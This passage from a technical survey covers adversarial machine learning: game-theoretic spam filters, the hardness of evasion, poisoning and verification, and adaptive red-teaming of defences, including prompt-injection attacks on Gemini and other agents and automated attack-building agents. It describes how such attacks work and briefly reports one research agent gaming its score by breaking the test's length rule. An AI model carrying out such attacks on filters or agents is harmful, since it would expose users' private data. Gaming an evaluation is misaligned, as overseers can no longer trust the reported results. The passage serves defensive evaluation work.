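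The 58% guarantee holds only if the table lists every route. Suppose the designer has not listed a third route, C, and detects only 10% of attacks on it, whichever of the other routes they are watching. The attacker uses C every time, and the guarantee falls to 10%. The calculation was correct for the routes listed, and more accurate figures for A and B would not have helped.

### When a game has only one equilibrium

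In the route game, the attacker gains whatever the designer loses, but this is not true of spam filtering. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) analyses games in which the two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites.

One player is the learner, who chooses the filter's weights. The other represents everyone who sends email, both spammers and legitimate senders, and chooses how to change the emails. Each player wants to minimise an objective made up of a loss, which depends on the filter's scores, and a regulariser. The regulariser penalises large weights for the learner and large changes to the emails for the senders. Both players choose at the same time, and each knows the other's objective and options.

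Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists under fairly ordinary conditions. The losses must be smooth and convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the regularisers must curve upwards everywhere, and each player's set of options must be bounded and have no gaps. The no-gaps condition can fail when features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present.

Their proof that there is only one equilibrium needs three more conditions:

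- The two players' losses have the same curvature. This holds, for example, if both use the logistic loss and one is the mirror image of the other. Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction.
- The strengths of the two regularisers, multiplied together, exceed a certain threshold. If changing emails becomes four times cheaper for the senders, the learner may have to penalise large weights four times as strongly.
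- Either both players give each email the same importance, or the cost of changing one email does not depend on how the senders change the others.

If these conditions fail, there may be several equilibria, and a designer who knows all of them still can't tell which one the other side will follow. Suppose legitimate senders can identify themselves with either of two electronic signatures, and the filter can check only one. It is an equilibrium for both sides to use the same signature, because neither gains by switching alone. But if the senders adopt one signature while the filter checks for the other, the filter blocks their mail and both sides lose. Brückner and colleagues show that the loss from such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large. This problem can't arise when the players' interests are exactly opposed, because every equilibrium strategy then guarantees a player the same minimum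 payoff.

These conditions are also easy to get wrong. The 2012 paper corrects a flaw that Kanzow found in the proof of Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 uniqueness theorem.

### When the attacker sees the design first

Spammers can send test messages to a filter before they launch a campaign, so the two sides do not choose at the same time. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that the Nash strategy may then be a bad choice for the learner. They consider it safe if the attacker also rationally plays the equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium, and the attacker has no information about the filter before creating the emails.

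They propose a Stackelberg game instead, in which the learner commits to a filter and the senders respond after seeing it. The learner predicts the senders' best response to each possible filter, then chooses the filter that performs best against that response. If the senders have several equally good responses, the learner assumes they will choose the one that is worst for the learner.

Committing first can help a designer who knows the attacker's goal. Suppose an undetected attack in the route game is worth 100 to the attacker through A but 40 through B, and the designer announces that they will watch A 70% of the time. An attack through A then goes undetected 25% of the time, so it is worth 25 on average. An attack through B goes undetected 62% of the time, so it is worth 24.8 on average. The attacker chooses A, and the designer detects 75% of attacks instead of 58%.

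This policy is fragile, though. If an undetected attack through B is really worth 41, that route is worth 25.4 on average, so the attacker switches to B and the designer detects only 38% of attacks. Watching A 36% of the time avoids this weakness because it detects 58% of attacks on either route.

The learner's problem is hard to compute because every candidate filter requires solving the senders' problem too. Brückner and Scheffer simplify it by letting the senders move an email to any point in feature space, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Some of these points match no real input, as in Kloft and Laskov's proof. With this simplification, the senders' best reply moves each email along the direction of the filter's weights, and one equation per email gives the distance. Standard software can then find a good solution, though not necessarily the best one.

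Brückner and Scheffer compared these filters with others on four collections of email, training on older messages and testing on later ones. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It did about as well as a filter based on the Nash equilibrium, with 16 wins and 14 losses. The game-based filters had little advantage on emails collected over only about three months, and their advantage also shrank as the training set grew. The senders of these emails had never seen any of the filters, so the tests show how well the filters cope with changes in email over time, but not how real spammers would respond to a Stackelberg filter.

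A design that is best for one exchange with an attacker may also be worse over many. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a detector that accepts only a narrow range of inputs. It is hard to evade, but an attacker who succeeds must imitate legitimate inputs very closely, so the designer will struggle to notice the attack or retrain the detector on it. A looser detector is easier to evade, but the attacks look less like legitimate inputs, so the designer can recover more easily. Sethi and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the importance of some features from attackers, so that the designer can use those features to detect later attacks.

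### The cost of finding a cheap evasion

Ranking words by weight found the best attack on the four-word filter, but it can fail when changes differ in cost. Suppose a spammer has to lower an email's score by 6. One word lowers it by 5 at a cost of 4, and two others each lower it by 3 at a cost of 3. The first word lowers the score most per unit of cost, but it isn't enough alone, and adding either of the others brings the total cost to 7. Using the other two words without the first lowers the score by 6 at a total cost of 6.

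Dalvi and colleagues point out that this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, which is the question of whether P equals NP.

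In practice, Dalvi and colleagues could compute the spammer's attack much faster by rounding the word scores slightly. The computation took about half a second per email when the cost of a word depended on its length, and less than 5 milliseconds when each added word or synonym cost the same.

Unlike that spammer, who knows every weight, the one in *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) knows none of them but can send emails to the filter and see which ones it blocks. This spammer starts with an ideal spam email that the filter blocks and a legitimate email that it accepts, and looks for an email that gets through with as few changes to the ideal one as possible.

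If the features can take any value, the spammer can estimate each weight by changing one feature at a time until the filter's answer changes. The lowest-cost attack then changes only the feature with the most weight relative to its cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the spammer can find an attack whose cost is as close as desired to the minimum with a polynomial number of queries.

Features that only record whether a word is present make this harder. A word with a small weight matters only in emails whose other words bring the score very close to the threshold, and there may be no such email. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

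But the spammer doesn't need to decide this. Lowd and Meek's method starts from the legitimate email and treats it as the ideal spam email with a long list of changes. It undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one whenever the result still gets through. It stops when neither step works.

In the four-word filter example, the ideal email contains "free" and "winner", and the legitimate one contains "meeting" and "invoice". The spammer starts with the legitimate email, which is four changes away from the ideal one. Restoring "free" gives a score of −1.3, so the email still gets through. Also restoring "winner" would raise the score to 0.2, and removing "meeting" instead would raise it to 0.5. The filter would block both versions, so the spammer leaves "winner" out and keeps "meeting". Removing "invoice" gives −0.3, which still gets through. The final email contains "free"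 and "meeting" and is two changes away from the ideal one. No single change to the ideal email would have got it past the filter.

If every change counts equally, this method never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. If another email got through with fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the current email combined, so the method would have found a replacement for those two.

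Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In each setting, the typical result had a cost at most 17% above the minimum, and no result was more than 50% above it. These figures leave out 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, in which the search never found a word that changed the filter's output. The typical number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words, and one run needed about 6.5 million. A polynomial number of queries can therefore be too many for a spammer who wants to avoid notice, although Lowd and Meek say that knowledge of spam filtering can reduce the number considerably.

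Some classifiers do defeat this kind of attacker. For example, a filter could block every email except two, where the attacker knows one of them but the other would serve the attacker much better. The attacker can find the other email only by guessing. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possibilities, and a faster computer does not reduce the number of queries needed. However, a filter that accepts only two emails has no practical use.

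### Why the best poisoning attack is hard to compute

Each attempt at a poisoning attack produces a different model. The attacker wants to choose poisoned data *P* to maximise

damage(*w*(*P*)), where *w*(*P*) minimises the training error on the clean data together with *P*.

This puts one optimisation inside another. To measure how much damage a particular *P* would do, the attacker first has to solve the learner's problem, usually by retraining the model. If the attacker can plant 10 examples from a list of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them, and trying every one would mean training that many models.

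The structure is the same as in the Stackelberg game, except that the attacker moves first and the learner replies. Brückner and Scheffer note that nested problems are NP-hard in general, even if every formula in them is linear. A particular poisoning problem may still be easy to solve. Against the centroid detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, for example, the attacker could find the best next point with simple geometry.

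Poisoning a spam filter can be just as simple. A 2011 paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate email. An attacker who wants the filter to block a particular legitimate email, such as a competitor's offer to a customer, can send spam containing that email's words. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it treats those words as signs of spam. If the attacker knows the email exactly, the best possible attack is to include all its words, so the attacker doesn't need to search for one. The attack also worked well when the attacker had only a 50% chance of guessing each word.

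### Proving that no attack exists

A designer would like to prove that no allowed change can make a network give a wrong answer. Randomised smoothing gives such a proof for a smoothed classifier, while exact verification checks the original network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exactly verifying a network of ReLUs is NP-complete.

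This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁ − *x*₂) is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up one such term for each condition. For each input *x* between 0 and 1, it also adds *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero only if *x* is 0 or 1. The total can reach zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always tell whether a ReLU network can produce a given output would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and these puzzles are NP-complete.

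Verification would be easy if the designer knew which ReLUs were on (passing their input through) and which were off, because the rest of the network is linear. With 300 ReLUs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by calculating the range of inputs each ReLU can receive. A ReLU whose input always lies between 0.2 and 1.5, for instance, is always on. If the input could be either positive or negative, a tool can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, recalculates the ranges, and drops any case it can already prove safe.

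An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It combines fast calculation of ranges with branch and bound. Another entrant, PyRAT, is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it will always reach a definite answer given enough time, but the competition limits how long tools can run.

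*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scored nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

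The problems give an idea of what researchers now attempt:

| Network | Size | Problem | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters | Check the advice over whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 116 seconds each |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Check changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel | 100 seconds each |
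| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Check changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 20 minutes each on average |

The original checks of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to check, because a change to one pixel of a large network's input can be easier to check than a change to every pixel of a small one's. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their designers made them small because transformers are difficult to verify.

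Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the limit may count as a successful attack on one machine and not on another. In 2026 the competition's organisers fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples. This makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but does not show what the network would do on a different system.

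### Worst cases and typical cases

If P does not equal NP, every polynomial-time verification method must fail on some ReLU networks. The theorem does not establish how common these networks are, or whether anyone would train one. The network built from a logic puzzle was constructed to be hard to verify. Designers can also make networks easier to verify, and some of the competition's networks were trained with methods that do this.

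The same function can even be easy to verify in one form and hard in another. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that fewer of its ReLUs are always on or always off. The new network gives the same output for every input, but a verification tool has to consider more cases.

Competition results don't show what is typical either. The organisers want problems that separate good tools from better ones, so the people who proposed the transformer problems removed every image that a simple method could verify. They also removed images for which a standard attack succeeded. A tool would therefore fail more often on the remaining images than on ordinary ones.

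A designer therefore cannot treat a hardness theorem as protection. Cryptographers also rely on hard problems, but they need problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, because a code that is unbreakable only in rare cases is useless. The theorems about evasion, poisoning and verification do not establish that kind of hardness. An attacker also does not need the lowest-cost evasion or the most damaging poison. Lowd and Meek's spammer accepts an attack with up to twice the minimum cost, and many real attackers succeed with simple tricks and no optimisation. The designer has the harder task, because proving security means ruling out every allowed attack, while an attacker needs only one that works.

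## Adversary-side evaluation: attacking the finished system

An evaluator who cannot prove that every attack fails can still look for one that succeeds. Trying inputs at random is rarely enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who can work out which input causes the failure needs only that one, so an adversary-side evaluator searches for it as an attacker would.

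### How an attack evaluation runs

The evaluator first specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change, which are three of the four parts of an adversary model. The evaluator doesn't have to specify the fourth, the attacker's strategy, because the purpose of the test is to find one that works.

A researcher who tests somebody else's defence should attack it within the limits its designers state. If the designers claim that a classifier withstands changes of Euclidean size up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack that needs a larger change as a break. Such an attack may show that the claim has little practical value, but the designers never claimed to stop it. A company testing its own product has no reason to accept such a limit unless real attackers would face it too.

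Next, the evaluator studies the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe their process in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They read the paper that proposes the defence, then its source code, and note reasons why it might fail. Each reason suggests an attack, which they try and then revise based on what goes wrong. The result is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the specific defence it faces. A static attack comes from a collection prepared earlier, usually against other systems.

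Adapting an attack often means changing the score that the search tries to maximise. Suppose a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. If the evaluator searches only for the image that the classifier gets most wrong, the detector may reject it. The score needs to reflect both whether the classifier is wrong and whether the detector accepts the image. Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers had tested their defences with a score that did not match attack success, so even a perfect search could have missed a working attack.

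The attacker then searches for an attack that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that covers most attacks on language models, in which the attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them by running them against the system, selects the best, and uses the results to propose better ones. The proposals can come from an algorithm, another language model or a person.

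The evaluator also needs a way to judge whether an attack succeeded. A program can do this for an image classifier by comparing its answer with the correct label, and for an assistant that can send emails by checking whether it sent the forbidden one. Deciding whether a piece of text is harmful takes a person or another model, and the choice of judge affects the measured success rate. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand, because a search can find text that the judge wrongly counts as a success when it hasn't beaten the defence.

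A new version of the system needs a new evaluation. Google DeepMind runs attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*.

An evaluator who attacks the finished system doesn't need a full analysis of adversary behaviour. They don't have to estimate attackers' preferences, as in the ADVISE simulations, or write a formula for the inputs attackers will send. They do need time, skill and access to the system. Access alone can take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that in a well-known 2018 study of nine defences, the researchers spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them.

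### Image defences that failed under adaptive attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. The defences' designers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that they withstood attackers who knew everything about the model. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences stopped attackers from getting a useful gradient but left the model's mistakes in place.

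Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the model, and that raising one pixel's brightness by 0.1 lowers the model's score for the correct answer by 0.3. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5. If the attacker raises it to 0.521, it still becomes 0.5 and the score stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives the attacker no direction to follow. But if the attacker raises the pixel to 0.56, it rounds to 0.6 and the score falls by 0.3. Athalye and colleagues find such changes by leaving out the rounding when they calculate the gradient, then testing the result on the defended model.

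Other defences altered each input at random, which made any single gradient unreliable, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Some defences put the image through so many repeated steps that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The researchers attacked these by restating the problem in different variables.

They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while keeping to each design's own rules. The six had between 0% and 9% robust accuracy when tested without additional defences, and the seventh had 55%. The remaining two defences did not obscure gradients. Their designers had trained the models on attacked images, and one model kept 47% robust accuracy, in line with its designers' claims.

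According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got round every one, although almost all the designers had already run adaptive attacks.

Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' and used only well-known tools. One defence was still designed to hide gradients two years after the study of obfuscated gradients. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could make the output jump.

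Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. They did not pick defences for being weak, though, and they reported every one they selected. All but one of the design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

### When a failed attack means a weak attacker

If an attack fails, either the defence works or the attacker has made a mistake, and the success rate looks the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because the evaluator made a correctable error in applying them. Designers are especially likely to miss such errors because they have just spent months trying to make the defence work.

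Some errors show up when the evaluator compares two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| An attack that takes one step beats one that takes many | The longer attack has more chances to improve the result |
| An attacker without access to the model's internals beats one with full access | The attacker with full access could use the same attack |
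| Random changes find errors where a gradient-based attack finds none | The gradient should lead to errors faster than chance does |
| Allowing much larger changes does not raise the success rate | All the smaller changes are still allowed |
| Allowing unlimited changes does not bring the success rate to 100% | The attacker could replace the whole image |

The rounding defence would show the third sign. If the attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.05, the gradient-based attack makes no progress, but about one random change in five raises the pixel from 0.52 to above 0.55 and lowers the score.

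Carlini and colleagues suggest many other checks. The evaluator can run the attack for twice as many steps and confirm that it does no better. They can also switch the defence off and make sure the attack works without it, or try the attack on a defence that somebody has already broken. Finally, they can prepare attacks on a similar, undefended model and see whether those attacks work on the defended one.

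An evaluator should also compare the results of different attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, with only 10 images in common. Together they fool it on 70 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%, but an evaluator who looked only at the averages would report 60%.

An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues say that some useless defences would satisfy their whole checklist, while some of the strongest defences do not. The checks catch mistakes people have made before, so they are less likely to help with a new kind of defence.

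### Language model defences in 2025

By 2025 many researchers had turned to language models and, according to Nasr and colleagues, had stopped testing adaptively. Designers tested defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or ran standard attack software without adapting it to each defence. Nasr and colleagues call this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

Much of the work concerns indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read a user's email and send replies. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user.

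In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early adaptive test of such an agent, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent used a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces and other settings. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute formed a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. The team developed new attacks on some of the tasks in one setting and tried them on the rest. The strongest existing attack had hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one hijacked it in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings, which the team had not designed them for.

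Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini over several rounds of defence and attack. In each test case, a fictional user told the model something private, such as a passport number, and then asked it to summarise an email or calendar event that contained the attacker's text. The attack succeeded only if the model used one of its tools to send the private information to the attacker. The attacker could not see the conversation, so the same text had to work in many conversations. The researchers measured success as the share of unseen test conversations in which the best attack text worked.

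In every scenario, at least one of three search methods succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences in more than 70% of conversations. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences, one at a time, and tested each search method both with an attack prepared against the undefended model and with one adapted to the defence. The adapted attack did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. It did worse in the other eight, which is a warning sign like those in the table, because an attacker who knows about a defence can always use the old attack instead. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences left the model vulnerable but gave the search poor feedback, much as obfuscated gradients do.

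For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind trained the model on large numbers of successful attacks. Attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0 had worked on the older model 92% of the time, and they worked on the new one only 18% of the time. Shi and colleagues then ran the searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself:

| Where the attacker's text was | Search method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
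|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A language model rewrites the most promising attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | One model writes attacks and another criticises them | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | The search adds random characters and keeps those that help | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | A language model rewrites the most promising attacks | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | One model writes attacks and another criticises them | 96.8% | 59.6% |
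| Calendar event | The search adds random characters and keeps those that help | 98.6% | 0% |

The training clearly helped, especially against random characters. It helped less against attacks in ordinary language, and least in the calendar scenario, whose tools Google DeepMind had left out of the training examples. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second round of searches.

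Adaptive attacks did not always succeed, however. A simple warning at the end of the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut the success rate of the strongest search method in the calendar scenario to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. Combining the warning with the training in Gemini 2.5 cut the rate to 6.2%. But the warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

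In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Two of the defences change the prompt so that the model can better tell the user's request from other text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains a model to ignore planted instructions. Its designers reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Four other defences use a separate model to filter out suspicious text. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

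The figures are good evidence that the designers learned very little from static attacks. They are not a ranking of the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could.

### Red teams, public competitions and automated search

Google DeepMind found its first successful injection attacks on Gemini by hand. Shi and colleagues say manual testing soon became impossible to scale, because the models changed quickly and their answers varied from run to run. An automated search can repeat the same test on every new version and produce thousands of attacks to use as training examples.

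People were still better than automated search at finding attacks in 2025. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke all of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, but they had only limited information about the systems they were attacking.

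In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on another competition, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's reply to the user. The 41 scenarios included shopping, programming and operating a computer through its screen. In most of them, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model judged its reply.

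The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes kept growing in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants were evidently not running out of ideas when the contest ended.

A competition attracts more varied attackers than a company could hire, but the organisers can't control how hard each one tries. In one competition, a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different order, so nobody could concentrate on a famous model, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Participants could still choose which scenarios to attack and when to give up.

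A competition can also supply attacks for testing other systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An evaluator testing a strong new model therefore can't rely on attacks collected from weaker models, and needs people or software to search for new attacks.

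Repeating an attack can help every kind of attacker, because a language model may respond differently to the same text each time. In its 2025 tests, CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks and succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average reached only 80% because some attacks hardly ever worked, even when repeated.

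### Whether software can adapt an attack

Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the thirteen defences they evaluated that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and somebody had to understand each defence to attack it.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. They noticed that experts build adaptive attacks from the same few kinds of components: a search algorithm, a score to maximise, and changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. Their program tries combinations of these components on a small set of images, keeps the best and tests them on more images.

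Yao and colleagues ran the program on 24 defences and compared it with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten of the models, and did about as well or slightly better on the others. However, it can only combine parts that people supply, and Yao and colleagues thought that no fully automated method at the time could invent truly new attacks.

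Language models can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, which removes some of that restriction. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 75 image defences to break: 51 used the original researchers' code or another real implementation, and 24 were tidy versions written as teaching exercises. An agent succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent on the exercises broke 18 of the 24 (75%), while the best on real code broke 11 of the 51 (21%).

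Carlini and colleagues recorded how far the best agent got with the real code. It ran 31 of the 51 defences in the required form, got usable gradients from 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11. It failed on most of the defences before it had attacked anything, often because the code was awkward or outdated. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. The result therefore measures programming ability more than the ability to think of an attack, and agents have become much better at programming since early 2025.

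*Claudini* (2026) describes more recent agents that had access to more than 30 existing attack algorithms for language models. An agent proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it and used the results to plan the next one, with little human help. The researchers then tested the best algorithms on cases the agent had not used.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens text for harmful content. The best existing algorithm got past it on 48% of 40 harmful requests, and the best new one on 80%. Another target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. The new algorithms succeeded against it in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after careful tuning.

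The agents mostly combined and tuned ideas from the existing algorithms, and they did much worse without them. They had also used unrelated models to develop the algorithms that were later tested on Meta-SecAlign, so the 100% result shows that agents can build a better general attack. It is weaker evidence that they can study an unfamiliar defence and find its weak point, as Tramèr and colleagues did. The test on the OpenAI model comes closer to showing this, because the agent worked on that model directly. But the researchers had already done part of the creative work by choosing the output that the attack should force.

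The agents needed supervision too. When one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game the test, for example by using a longer attack text than the rules allowed. This raised its score, but its attacks did no better on unseen cases.

Other groups have built similar systems. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own attack program and keeps the changes that raise its score. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an AI system researches weaknesses in commercial agents, then tests its findings on new cases with one attack each. The attacks succeeded in 47.0% of these cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival search method.

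Tramèr and colleagues' claim now looks too strong. Software can do much of the adapting when a program can score each attempt, and each attempt on a defence in *AutoAdvExBench* cost only $0.51 to $3.74. People still set the rules, choose the score and check for cheating. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated research. That seems a reasonable minimum, since an attacker can run the test if the designer doesn't.

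### Whether attackers with full access are realistic

Few attackers have a copy of the model, the defence's source code and as much computing time as they want. An evaluator who assumes all three may reject a defence that would have stopped every likely attacker.

Some of the tests above give the attacker unusual advantages. Dziemian and colleagues let participants read the agent's conversation before writing an attack, and they acknowledge that real attackers would rarely see it. Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini without the additional safeguards it has in Google's products. The algorithms in *Claudini* need gradients, so an attacker can't run them directly on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

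Carlini and colleagues reply that designers should not count on keeping a defence's design secret. They allow a defence to depend on a secret if the owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a defence's design usually fails the first because it is hard to replace after a leak.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much keeping a defence's design secret would help, using a defence called MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden one. If the agent takes the same action both times, planted text probably caused it. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only in the first run, and these attacks succeeded 95% of the time. A search that used no information about the defence still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the design secret would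 have given users little protection.

The same researchers defend giving attackers plenty of computing power. Encryption can be broken in principle, but doing so would take more computation than anyone can perform. They argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours lacks that protection, because a determined attacker can rent such a cluster.

These replies justify full access when a designer is deciding whether a defence is strong enough to rely on. However, the success rates do not predict what ordinary attackers will achieve, and a defence that fails the test may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they tested, yet they consider filters useful as one layer of protection because they are easy to add and stop some less sophisticated attacks.

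## Why attack results depend on the data behind them

An attack success rate is an average over the cases the evaluator chose to test, so different cases can give a different rate for the same system. The evaluator's choice of attacks, number of attempts and way of judging success can also change the rate.

### What goes into a success rate

Suppose an evaluator attacks a system on *n* test cases. Let *s*_i be 1 if at least one allowed attempt on case *i* succeeds, and 0 if none does. The attack success rate is then

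(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_n)/*n*.

Whether a given *s* is 0 or 1 depends on more than the case itself:

| What the result depends on | Example for a spam filter |
|---|---|
| Test cases | The spam emails that the evaluator tries to get past the filter |
| Data that trained the target | The emails from which the filter learned its word weights |
| Data the attacker used | The emails on which the attacker practised, or trained a substitute filter |
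| Set of attacks | Misspelling words, adding innocent words, or both |
| Budget | How many words the attacker may change, and how many versions they may send |
| Judge of success | A program that reads the filter's answer, or a person who also checks that the message still makes sense |

The first three rows together describe the dependence on data that Biggio and colleagues conceded in their 2014 experiments. The other three are choices that vary between evaluators, so two published rates may differ even when the data are identical.

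The mix of test cases can change the rate a great deal. Suppose an attack gets 10% of pill advertisements and 60% of fake invoices past a filter, and two evaluators each try it on 100 emails:

| Type of spam | Success rate | Emails in first collection | Successes | Emails in second collection | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill advertisements | 10% | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Fake invoices | 60% | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
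| All | | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

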